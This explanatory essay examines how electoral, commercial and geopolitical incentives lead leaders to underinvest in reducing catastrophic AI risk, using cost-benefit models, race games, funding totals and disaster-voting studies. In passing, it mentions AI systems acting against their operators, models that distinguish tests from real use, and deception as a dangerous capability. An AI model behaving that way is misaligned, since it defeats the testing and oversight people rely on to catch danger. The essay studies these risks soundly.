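# AI risk and the incentives of elections, quarterly earnings and national competition

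## What is the mismatch between AI risk and the people who decide about it?

Advanced AI brings large benefits and, in the view of many researchers, some chance of catastrophe: mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI systems, or extinction. A fairly small number of people decide how fast companies build these systems and how much safety work comes first. Most of them run frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time, and the rest are ministers and officials. A common argument holds that these people gain from winning the next election, pleasing shareholders or staying ahead of a rival country, and that none of those gains depends on how large the risk is. Writers often call this problem short-termism, but the term covers at least four different causes, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

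Suppose a company has trained a new model, and its safety staff ask for six more months of work before release.

A minister who orders a six-month delay to an AI release, with an election next year, faces a furious company, postponed investment and perhaps slightly lower growth. If the delay prevents harm, few people will vote for the minister because of it. The company's chief executive loses half a year of revenue and has to explain the loss to shareholders who can replace her. If a competitor releases something similar in the second month, she loses some customers permanently. A government with a rival abroad sees the delay as giving away six months of its lead, possibly in a technology with military uses.

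Everyone else waits half a year for a better product. The delay is a real loss, since the product may help doctors and scientists, but it is a modest one for most people, and in return their chance of dying in a catastrophe falls a little. Hardly any of them have a say, because most live in other countries, many are children, and a great many are not born yet.

### The danger and who decides about it

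The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society at large. More than one of these could lead to catastrophe. Someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon, or AI systems might act against their operators' wishes in ways nobody can reverse. Estimates of how likely such outcomes are differ enormously.

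AI companies make most of the decisions about AI risk. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards after their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans that year for managing such risks. Bengio and colleagues report that most of this risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Governments can step in, but they face what the researchers call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

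Refusing to delay a release does not prove bad incentives. An executive may sincerely believe the risk is negligible, or doubt that six months would make the model any safer. That doubt is reasonable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. The argument about incentives is narrower than a charge of recklessness, since it concerns what decision-makers would do even if they accepted that the risk was large and that delay would reduce it.

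### Four causes behind one word

Most people attribute the mismatch to short horizons. A person's horizon is how far ahead the consequences of a choice still matter to them. The Dish's *The Politics Of Unlikely Disasters* (2011) includes an example that Richard Posner, then a US appeals judge and a leading writer on law and economics, gave after Japan's 2011 earthquake. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and a politician looks five years ahead, he will be reluctant to spend much on preventing it, because the money must come from higher taxes or from services that voters enjoy now. The chance that the disaster strikes within those five years is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 percent. The chance that it strikes within a century is 63 percent.

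Most people care gradually less about a benefit or cost the further in the future it lies, rather than ignoring everything after a fixed date. A discount rate describes how much weight the benefit or cost loses for each year of delay. At 10 percent a year, 100 units next year count as about 91 today.

Posner had earthquakes in mind, and his argument fits AI only loosely. AI capabilities change within months, whereas the yearly probability of an earthquake barely changes. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. If the danger arrived within one term of office, even a minister who looks only five years ahead would have a selfish reason to care, and short horizons would explain less of why the risk is neglected.

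An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker, as when factory smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry. Courts can often deal with such harm afterwards by making the factory pay. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) explains that this fails for the largest harms because no award of damages can make up for millions of deaths, so the prospect of paying one hardly affects behaviour beforehand.

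Johnson's main example is a particle accelerator that Brookhaven, a US government laboratory, started up in 2000. One risk model had put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that the experiment would create a particle able to destroy the Earth. US agencies that regulate private firms often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), later theoretical work strengthened the case that the accident is impossible, so the laboratory was probably right about the physics. Still, an organisation that wanted to run the experiment decided for everyone on Earth whether to go ahead.

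Safety has the same problem in reverse, because much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. This makes it a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not that country paid, as a telescope that spots a dangerous asteroid would. In *Coping with catastrophic risks*, a Project Syndicate essay published a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Posner wrote that smaller and poorer countries hold back in the hope that larger ones will pay, and the larger ones hold back to avoid rewarding this free-riding. Similarly, a government that delays a dangerous AI model uses its own voters' money to protect the world's eight billion people.

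The third cause is a contest, in which the prize depends on being ahead of rivals. If two companies both wait six months, they keep their places, but a company that waits alone falls behind. Contests can produce a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, every fishing boat catches a few more fish until there are none left. In an assurance game, by contrast, each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the others will, like two people who would carry a piano together but would not try it alone. Trustworthy information about the other side may be enough to solve an assurance game, but the fishing boats need a quota and someone to enforce it.

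Planning further ahead does not solve the problem of national competition. A government that plans fifty years ahead may race harder than one that plans five years ahead, because it takes into account more of the years it could spend behind its rivals.

Finally, a prevented disaster is hard to see. Tyler John, a philosopher who spoke on political short-termism early in the coronavirus pandemic, noted that voters spend little effort imagining the future and judge politicians by the very recent past. He argued that this pushes politicians towards gains that people can see. The problem is worst for unfamiliar dangers. Posner spoke of an "imagination cost", according to RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), a write-up of his talk at the research institute Resources for the Future. He meant that such hazards strike most people as too weird to take seriously until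 they have watched one happen. Similarly, the philosopher Toby Ord said in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that people learn from a disaster while they can still feel its sting, which often means "within a couple of election cycles".

Nuclear war is a partial exception. In *The Precipice*, Ord recounts how it worried both elites and ordinary people around the world, even though it had never happened on the scale they feared. But the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and concern faded when the Cold War ended.

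John's list of causes is a useful check on these four. It distinguishes epistemic causes (people do not know enough about the future), motivational ones (they do not care enough about it) and institutional ones (they know and care, but the system stops them from acting). Horizons, visibility and indifference to future people all fit somewhere in that scheme, but it leaves out races between companies or states, which is a serious gap for AI.

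### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a six-month delay loses the decision-maker 10 units of profit, votes or standing. It averts an expected social loss of 1,000 units, for instance by removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million. An expected loss is an average, as when Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, counts a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century as 2,500 deaths a year. The decision-maker bears 0.5 percent of the social loss, or 5 units.

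Leaving aside other people's losses from the delay, society gains 1,000 units of safety for a loss of 10. The decision-maker receives 0.5 percent of the gain, which is 5, but bears the whole loss of 10, and so releases the model on time.

Now lengthen the horizon. Suppose the harm would arrive in ten years. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the decision-maker's 5 units count as 1.9 today. With no discounting at all they count as 5, which is still only half the cost. Perfect patience does not change the choice, because patience can restore only the decision-maker's own share of the loss, and that share is too small. Delay pays when

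share of loss × total loss × discount factor > cost of delay,

where the discount factor is the weight left after ten years, here about 0.39. A larger share gives a different picture:

| Share of the loss borne | Value today at 10% a year | Value with no discounting | Choice, if delay costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9 | 5 | Release in both cases |
| 2% | 7.7 | 20 | Delay only if patient |
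| 5% | 19.3 | 50 | Delay in both cases |

A short time horizon changes the decision only in the middle row. Anyone who proposes longer terms of office or less frequent company reporting as a remedy for AI risk assumes, usually without saying so, that decision-makers are in that row.

Competition affects the other side of the inequality by increasing the loss from delay. Suppose 8 of the 10 units lost by delaying come from customers who leave for a rival that did not wait. If a rule limits every competitor at once, those customers stay and the loss falls to 2 units. The original 5 units of benefit are then enough to justify the delay, even though nobody has become more patient or more exposed to the harm.

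Two competing AI companies might both wait without a rule, depending on how much one gains by hurrying while the other waits. Suppose each company's delay averts 1,000 units of social loss, and each company bears 0.5 percent of both losses. Each delay then saves each company 5 units. If both wait, each saves 10 and gives up 2 by waiting, so it ends with 8. If neither waits, each gets 0. A company that waits alone also loses 8 units' worth of customers and ends at −5. If its rival picks up all of those customers, the rival ends with 13. That is more than 8, so both hurry and get nothing, which is a collective action problem. If most of those customers stop buying and the rival picks up only 1 unit's worth, it ends with 6, which is worse than waiting together. The companies are then in an assurance game, and a credible promise to wait might be enough. Formal models of AI races build on this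 kind of comparison.

The example also raises an objection to the argument. The decision-maker is 5 units short of choosing delay, and other people stand to lose 995. Anyone who weighs strangers' losses at slightly more than half a percent of their own would wait, and surely many executives and ministers care that much. Selfishness alone is therefore a weak explanation for why leaders who say they are worried press ahead. Doubt that delay would avert anything and the belief that somebody else would release an equally dangerous model first probably matter more.

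### Where the idea comes from

Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) argues in economic terms that asteroids, particle accelerators, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism get less attention than they deserve. Posner divided yearly spending on a danger by the loss it would cause, which gives the yearly probability at which the spending would make sense. The United States spent about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. For a two-kilometre asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, that sum implied a yearly chance of about 1 in 800 million, far below the estimated chance of 1 in 250,000.

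Parson reviewed the book and found the asteroid case persuasive but the general method weak. The ratio does not account for whether more money would reduce the danger, and if nothing can reduce it, the right amount to spend is zero. The same objection applies to AI, because it is far from settled how much a given delay or budget would improve safety. Posner's account of why governments neglect such dangers has held up better. In 2005 he listed short terms of office as only one cause, alongside officials' limited attention, free riding between countries and people's difficulty with low probabilities.

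In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described reducing existential risk as a global public good and made a moral case for ranking it above all others. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and he argued that the biggest such risks come from technologies that people have yet to develop. Most of the people who would benefit from reducing existential risk belong to future generations, so they cannot vote for it or help pay for it.

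Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) argues more broadly that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that people lack the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes they could never undo. On this view, handing the decisions to experts would not easily solve the problem, because the book documents carelessness among scientists too, including those who judged whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and those responsible for keeping any lunar microbes brought back by the Apollo missions from contaminating the Earth.

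AI was marginal to this literature at first. Posner mentioned superintelligent machines but set them aside, arguing that they would need decades of scientific advances to become a real threat. In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, gave a talk on why markets and governments are likely to underinvest in reducing extinction risk. The Australian Treasury (2026) published the text, which focuses on global public goods and externalities between generations and uses advanced AI as its first case study.

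## How much is reducing AI risk worth, and how much is spent on it?

Arguing that the world neglects AI risk requires some idea of how much spending would be enough. Economists have a standard method for putting a money value on small chances of death, which governments already use for road safety and pollution rules. Applied to AI, it supports spending much more than anyone spends now, even for a country that counts only the benefits to its own living citizens. It gives much weaker support to spending the very large shares of national income that one well-known model recommends. The case for research is also stronger than the case for delay.

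### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million and, on average, prevent one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the total that many people would pay for a little more safety, not a price at which anyone would sell their own life.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or they can look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work such as servicing nuclear reactors. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

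They then apply the method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so an average American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in one. Suppose a ten-year programme lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's chance of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
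| American lives saved, on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came today | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if it comes in ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |

The programme they propose would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test. Most of their assumptions make the programme look less worthwhile. They use the lowest value per life and the highest discount rate that US agencies apply, assume the government pays the full cost at the start, and leave out benefits to people in other countries. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

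AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion of the money over the decade, while roughly $300 billion would go to pandemic defences, including a network that checks waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. By the same arithmetic, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

The weak step is the assumption that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They think half a percentage point is a better guess, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. Both numbers are guesses that no experiment could check.

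### A model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate directly how much should be spent on reducing AI risk. During Covid-19, he notes, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly by working and shopping less, in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of people. Many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones uses the Covid example to show that people accept big losses to avoid dying, not to suggest that 4 percent was the right response.

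In his model a country chooses what share of its income to spend on safety each year until the danger either strikes or passes. His main case rests on four assumptions:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, ten years from now.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption.

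The country should keep spending until the safety gained from one more dollar is worth only as much as the consumption given up. Jones finds that this happens at 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. In 10 million simulations with other values for the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

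The main result fails a simple check. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting someone's chance of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. GDP per head is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it each year for ten years costs about $134,000. The equation seems to include ten years of spending in the calculation of how far the risk falls, but only one year in the calculation of what people give up.

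If the equation counts both costs and benefits over all ten years, the best amount to spend at a 1 percent risk is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the corrected equation still recommends spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. The simulations use the uncorrected equation, so their average is also too high.

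How much risk a dollar removes therefore matters as much as the size of the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that a dollar spent on their programme removes roughly 20 times as much risk as a dollar does in Jones's main case. Both assumptions might be reasonable for different amounts of money. The first few billion dollars can go to obvious gaps, such as testing methods that nobody has had time to develop, but it is much harder to say what the three-hundredth billion would achieve.

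### What future generations add

None of these calculations counts people who are not yet born. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive because it would also prevent an enormous number of future lives.

Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could not use this argument because it would justify too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, almost any sacrifice today is worth making for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. A government that accepted this could pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or keep people permanently in sealed underground colonies, trained to rebuild civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund such measures, and voters would remove it.

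They also argue that such a government would gain little extra safety, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. In their example, an engineered germ has a 10 percent chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape, reducing the total risk by half a percentage point. If an early-warning network had already halved the chance that an escaped germ destroys civilisation, safer laboratories would reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

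In their view, longtermism mainly adds measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a small group could survive and start again. They would let voters decide how much to spend on these. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

Counting future people affects the recommended spending more if safety is expensive. When Jones adds one future generation as large as today's population, the recommended spending in his main case rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. With the correction described above, it rises from zero to about 5 percent. So a government can justify spending billions on AI safety without considering distant generations, but if it thinks the risk is only 1 percent, it may need to give them some weight to justify spending hundreds of billions.

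Today's citizens would gain from the first few billions spent, so indifference to future generations cannot be the main reason governments do not spend the money. Shulman and Thornley blame both a collective action problem among citizens and the weak incentive politicians have to prevent disasters that have not happened.

### What the world spends

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million in 2020 on reducing existential risk from AI. Spending has grown a lot since. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who gives money in the field, includes these figures for philanthropies:

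| Funder | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Longview | over $60 million | Money it directed in 2025, more than double the year before |
| Longview | $177 million | Growth in the total on its website from the end of 2025 to June 2026 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | Planned donations in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | Planned grants |
| Coefficient Giving | about $1 billion | Reported giving in 2025 to all causes, including many unrelated to AI |

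Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, publishes only some of its grants, so the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* cannot report the funder's full spending on AI safety. Another funder on the list planned to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026. A deliberately high estimate of the total is about $2.5 billion. It counts every dollar from these two funders, doubles Longview's half-year figure and adds the other two funders.

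In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend on reducing AI risk is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, and a generous estimate of total philanthropic spending on this is less than 1 percent of that sum.

The total leaves out two large items: the safety teams inside AI companies and the public AI safety institutes that Britain, Canada and other countries run. Adding those budgets to the total would count some money twice, because governments, companies and philanthropies jointly fund projects such as Britain's Alignment Project. But even if companies and institutes spent another $5 billion a year, the total would stay below 3 percent of the $310 billion.

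Investment in AI itself is far larger. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre investments. These totals cover planned spending over several years, so comparing them with one year's grants is misleading. Even a large gap would not prove much, because data centres cost more than researchers and there is no reason safety should get any particular share of the total. Comparing safety spending with what safety is worth is more informative, and by that measure the shortfall is clearest for the next few billion dollars.

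Funding totals also omit some of what countries could do to reduce AI risk. Jones counts output lost during the pandemic as spending. By the same logic, a company that delays a product to test it is spending on safety, though no grant database would include the delay.

### Using probabilities that nobody can measure

Every figure above depends on an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and those estimates are opinions. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley point out that in an earlier survey, AI researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in wording. They rely partly on Ord, who put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10 percent. Participants in a forecasting tournament gave a much lower figure, roughly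 a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI this century. None of these estimates covers the next ten years alone, the period that matters in Jones's main case.

A newer survey asked a different question and got more alarming answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and change their answers. The experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, the average estimate was 21.5 percent.

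But a catastrophe in that survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Covid-19 cost the United States alone an estimated $16 trillion. It would be a serious mistake to use the survey's percentages in a calculation about 5 billion deaths. Saeri and colleagues also describe their numbers as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects to basing policy on numbers like these. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that expected-value calculations work best with frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin flips, and that polls of experts about something unprecedented only resemble such frequencies. They also think the method favours dangers with short causal chains that are easy to model. Human rights abuses, for example, could weaken democracy, which could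 leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat, but few people estimate the probability of that. They object that multiplying a small probability by a nearly infinite number of future people makes every present concern look trivial. They see Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety research as evidence that such thinking already attracts too much money.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation and Jones's main case leave out future generations, so the objection about infinite numbers of future people does not apply to them. They are still open to the objection about expert polls, which rules out any confident claim that a country should spend 8 percent of its GDP rather than 2 percent or nothing.

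This weakens the case for smaller sums much less, because that case doesn't need an exact probability. Someone who opposes spending another $10 billion on AI safety over a decade must believe that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by less than about 1 in 65,000. Someone could believe that, for instance because they think today's safety research is useless, but a government that spends nothing is still relying on a judgment about an unmeasured probability, just as one that spends billions is.

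Loi and colleagues also point out that a value per life can't account for dignity, fairness or who gets to decide. This is a good reason to look closely at what the money buys, and perhaps to spend some of it on courts, regulators and elections, but it is a weaker reason to spend less in total.

### The cost of waiting

Research costs only money, whereas delaying AI also postpones whatever good it would do. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones examined how much risk that good is worth by supposing that AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone.

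How much AI risk a society should accept in exchange for greater wealth depends heavily on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. If every doubling of income adds about the same amount of wellbeing, the society should accept a risk of up to 35 percent. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, people who are already comfortable have less reason to risk their lives for more money, and the limit falls to 4.9 percent. Even infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1 percent.

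If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the 4.9 percent limit rises to 29 percent. Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, but years of life gained can be compared directly with years of life lost.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and would have about 1,400 if AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence now would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If AI added only 20 years to a life, the limit would be 33 percent.

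That comparison is between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom gets more cautious answers when people can wait for safety to improve. Roughly, they should keep waiting while another year's delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than their ordinary risk of dying that year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20 percent, the best wait is about eight months, and at 5 percent they should not wait.

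The model probably exaggerates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but the actual worldwide rate, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.8 percent. Most people now alive would survive a delay of a few years. The model also leaves out future generations, and Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Critics still read it as a case for speed. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom calls that position abhorrent and says that, at 58, he worries AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

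Whether the six-month delay in the previous section is worthwhile depends on what the delayed model can do. About 31 million people die in six months. If the model would stop all those deaths from the day of its release, a delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would be too small. But no ordinary new model does anything like this, and Bostrom expects even AI systems just short of full general intelligence to lower death rates slowly, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most patients. His argument is therefore a serious objection to a long ban on superintelligence but a weak one to six more months of testing now.

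In these models, caring less about the future does not always make people more willing to take risks with AI. When the only benefit of AI is a longer life, Bostrom finds that people who discount the future should wait longer, because they care more about surviving the next few years than about the centuries they might gain. A discount rate of 3 percent lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also much better, impatience can shorten the wait instead. In Jones's model, a society that barely discounts the future should accept a risk of about 90 percent if AI halves the death rate, since every later generation would live longer too. If AI does not reduce the death rate, discounting the future less makes the society more cautious.

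More spending on safety research would benefit both people who want superintelligence soon and people who fear it. In Bostrom's example with a 50 percent starting risk, suppose more money let researchers cut the risk by half each year instead of by a tenth. The best wait before launch would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to about 3 percent.

Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. This works only if whoever controls the system is willing and able to withhold it if tests go badly.

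## Do elections make governments neglect disasters that have not happened yet?

If today's voters would gain from the first few billions spent on AI safety, a politician who wants their votes ought to spend the money. Political scientists have studied why politicians often don't spend on prevention even when voters would benefit, mostly by looking at floods, hurricanes and earthquakes. Governments can spend on preparedness before a disaster to reduce the damage, or on relief afterwards to help the victims. Election results suggest that voters reward relief and ignore preparedness, while surveys suggest that most people would rather have preparedness. Both findings are probably right, because voters rarely notice preparedness and often doubt that it will work.

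### How elections could discourage prevention

Many theories of elections start from retrospective voting, in which people judge a government by what happened while it was in power. This requires little knowledge, since voters do not need to understand economic policy to notice that they have lost their jobs. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Taheri Hosseinkhani, 2025) describes a long dispute about how well voters judge governments this way. Some researchers think voters punish governments for any misfortune, including droughts and, in a much-contested example, shark attacks. Others think voters overlook the misfortune and judge how the government responded. On either view, voters react to events that happened, not to a flood that a levee prevented.

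Voters can credit a politician more easily for disaster relief than for prevention. A farmer who receives a cheque for ruined crops can see the benefit directly, but a voter has to imagine the flood that would have happened without a levee to give a politician credit for it.

The benefits of prevention may also arrive after the politician has left office. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the US government began a project to improve the city's levees by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, before the work was finished. No president in those forty years could expect much credit for speeding it up.

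A successor can also cancel the policy. In the late 1990s FEMA, the US disaster agency, ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle, where the programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage. Relief is safer for a politician because a successor cannot cancel payments that victims have already spent.

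Longer terms of office would help when benefits are delayed, and perhaps when programmes are cancelled, but they would not give governments more reason to build a levee whose value voters cannot see.

### When a precaution looks like a waste

Voters can also punish a politician for being too careful. After California's 2019 wildfires, people demanded to know why the state had not burned off more undergrowth in advance. If it had spent heavily on doing so and no fires had come, they might have complained about the cost. *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models this dilemma mathematically.

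In the model, a politician who wants only to be re-elected can either prevent a possible disaster, at a cost, or do nothing. A competent politician knows how likely the disaster is, while an incompetent one knows only the average likelihood. Voters cannot tell which kind they have.

If a politician does nothing and the disaster strikes, she loses the election. If she acts, voters may later find out whether the danger was real. For example, a new floodgate might let through a little harmless water, proving that a flood was coming. If voters learn there was no danger, she loses. If they never find out, they re-elect her, because they know a competent politician acts only when the threat is fairly serious.

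Let p be the probability of the disaster and y the chance that voters never learn whether the precaution was necessary. A politician who does nothing keeps her job with probability 1 − p. One who acts keeps it with probability y + (1 − y)p. Acting is therefore better for her when

p > (1 − y) / (2 − y).

| Chance that voters never find out | She acts if the disaster is more likely than |
|---|---|
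| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Voters would usually want the politician to act on much less likely threats than she does. In Fishman and Klunover's model, prevention is worth its cost whenever a threat is more likely than average. If the average probability is 5 percent and voters find out half the time, she ignores every threat with a probability between 5 and 33 percent.

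In the model, the politician becomes more willing to take a precaution when voters cannot tell whether it was necessary. These voters always know that she acted and that her precaution works, and are unsure only whether the threat was real. Actual voters may not know that a flood programme exists, so the result is compatible with the complaint that nobody gives credit for invisible prevention.

The model suggests that a minister has little electoral incentive to delay an AI release by six months. If a foreign company releases a similar system on time and nothing goes wrong, voters will probably decide that the delay was pointless. That puts the minister near the top row of the table, where a politician who cares only about re-election acts only if disaster is more likely than not.

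More sophisticated voters, who also consider what a decision reveals about the politician's competence, make matters worse. If incompetent politicians always take precautions, voters treat a precaution as a sign of incompetence and remove anyone who takes one, so politicians stop taking them. The reverse happens if incompetent politicians never take precautions. The only stable outcomes are that every politician acts, however small the danger, or that none does, however large. Either way, a competent politician's knowledge goes unused. Fishman and Klunover conclude that voters can get better policies by judging only whether the last decision turned out well.

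However, the model goes too far in assuming that a disaster always ends a political career. Taheri Hosseinkhani studied US mayoral elections from 1989 to 2021 and found that sitting mayors gained more than 6 percentage points when a disaster struck in the same quarter as the election. Earlier disasters made no difference. *How COVID-19 affects voting for incumbents* reports a similar pattern in France's 2020 local elections, where mayors gained votes in the areas that the virus had hit hardest. If a crisis can make leaders more popular, they have even less selfish reason to prevent one than the model implies.

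### What voters have rewarded

The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which combines federal spending records, disaster damage and presidential election results for more than 3,000 US counties. It covers the five elections from 1988 to 2004 and adds up the federal spending and damage in each county over the three years before each election. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and money for clearing debris. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

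Healy and Malhotra checked whether the president's party did unusually well in counties where it had spent unusually large amounts. They compared each county with itself at other elections, because rich or rural counties may always vote differently from others. They also removed the national swing, since a popular president gains votes everywhere.

Voters rewarded disaster relief. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more relief nationwide over a four-year cycle would cost about $122 million and win about 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per vote. Only payments to individuals had this effect. Relief spending on shared benefits such as debris removal won no detectable votes, and neither did spending on preparedness.

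The government's budget followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. Counties that had received more of it over the previous two election cycles suffered less damage in the next one:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
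|---|---|---|
| Damage avoided in one cycle by 1% more preparedness | 0.105% × $47.0 billion | $49.4 million |
| Cost of 1% more preparedness | 1% × $670 million | $6.7 million |
| Damage avoided per dollar in one cycle | $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million | $7.37 |
| Damage avoided per dollar over all later cycles | $7.37 ÷ 0.48 | about $15 |

The last step is to add up the benefits, which shrink by about a third every four years because flood defences wear out and money invested elsewhere would have earned interest.

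The statistical margin of error on the damage estimate alone means the $15 could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even $3 is well above the cost. The $15 is also an average for past projects, and the next project would probably save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate of $13 saved per dollar.

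Healy and Malhotra's results do not fit the usual idea of short-sightedness, although they call voters "myopic". If voters remembered only the last few months, spending in the final year should have won more votes than spending spread over three years, and it did not. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which made up about 45 percent of the total. This is evidence against short terms being the main problem, but it is not decisive, because a levee finished within one term may not face a flood for decades.

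Project Impact may be an exception. The programme worked closely with local businesses and community leaders, so people were more likely to have heard of it. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in participating counties than elsewhere. Those counties may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that politicians can win votes with prevention that people notice.

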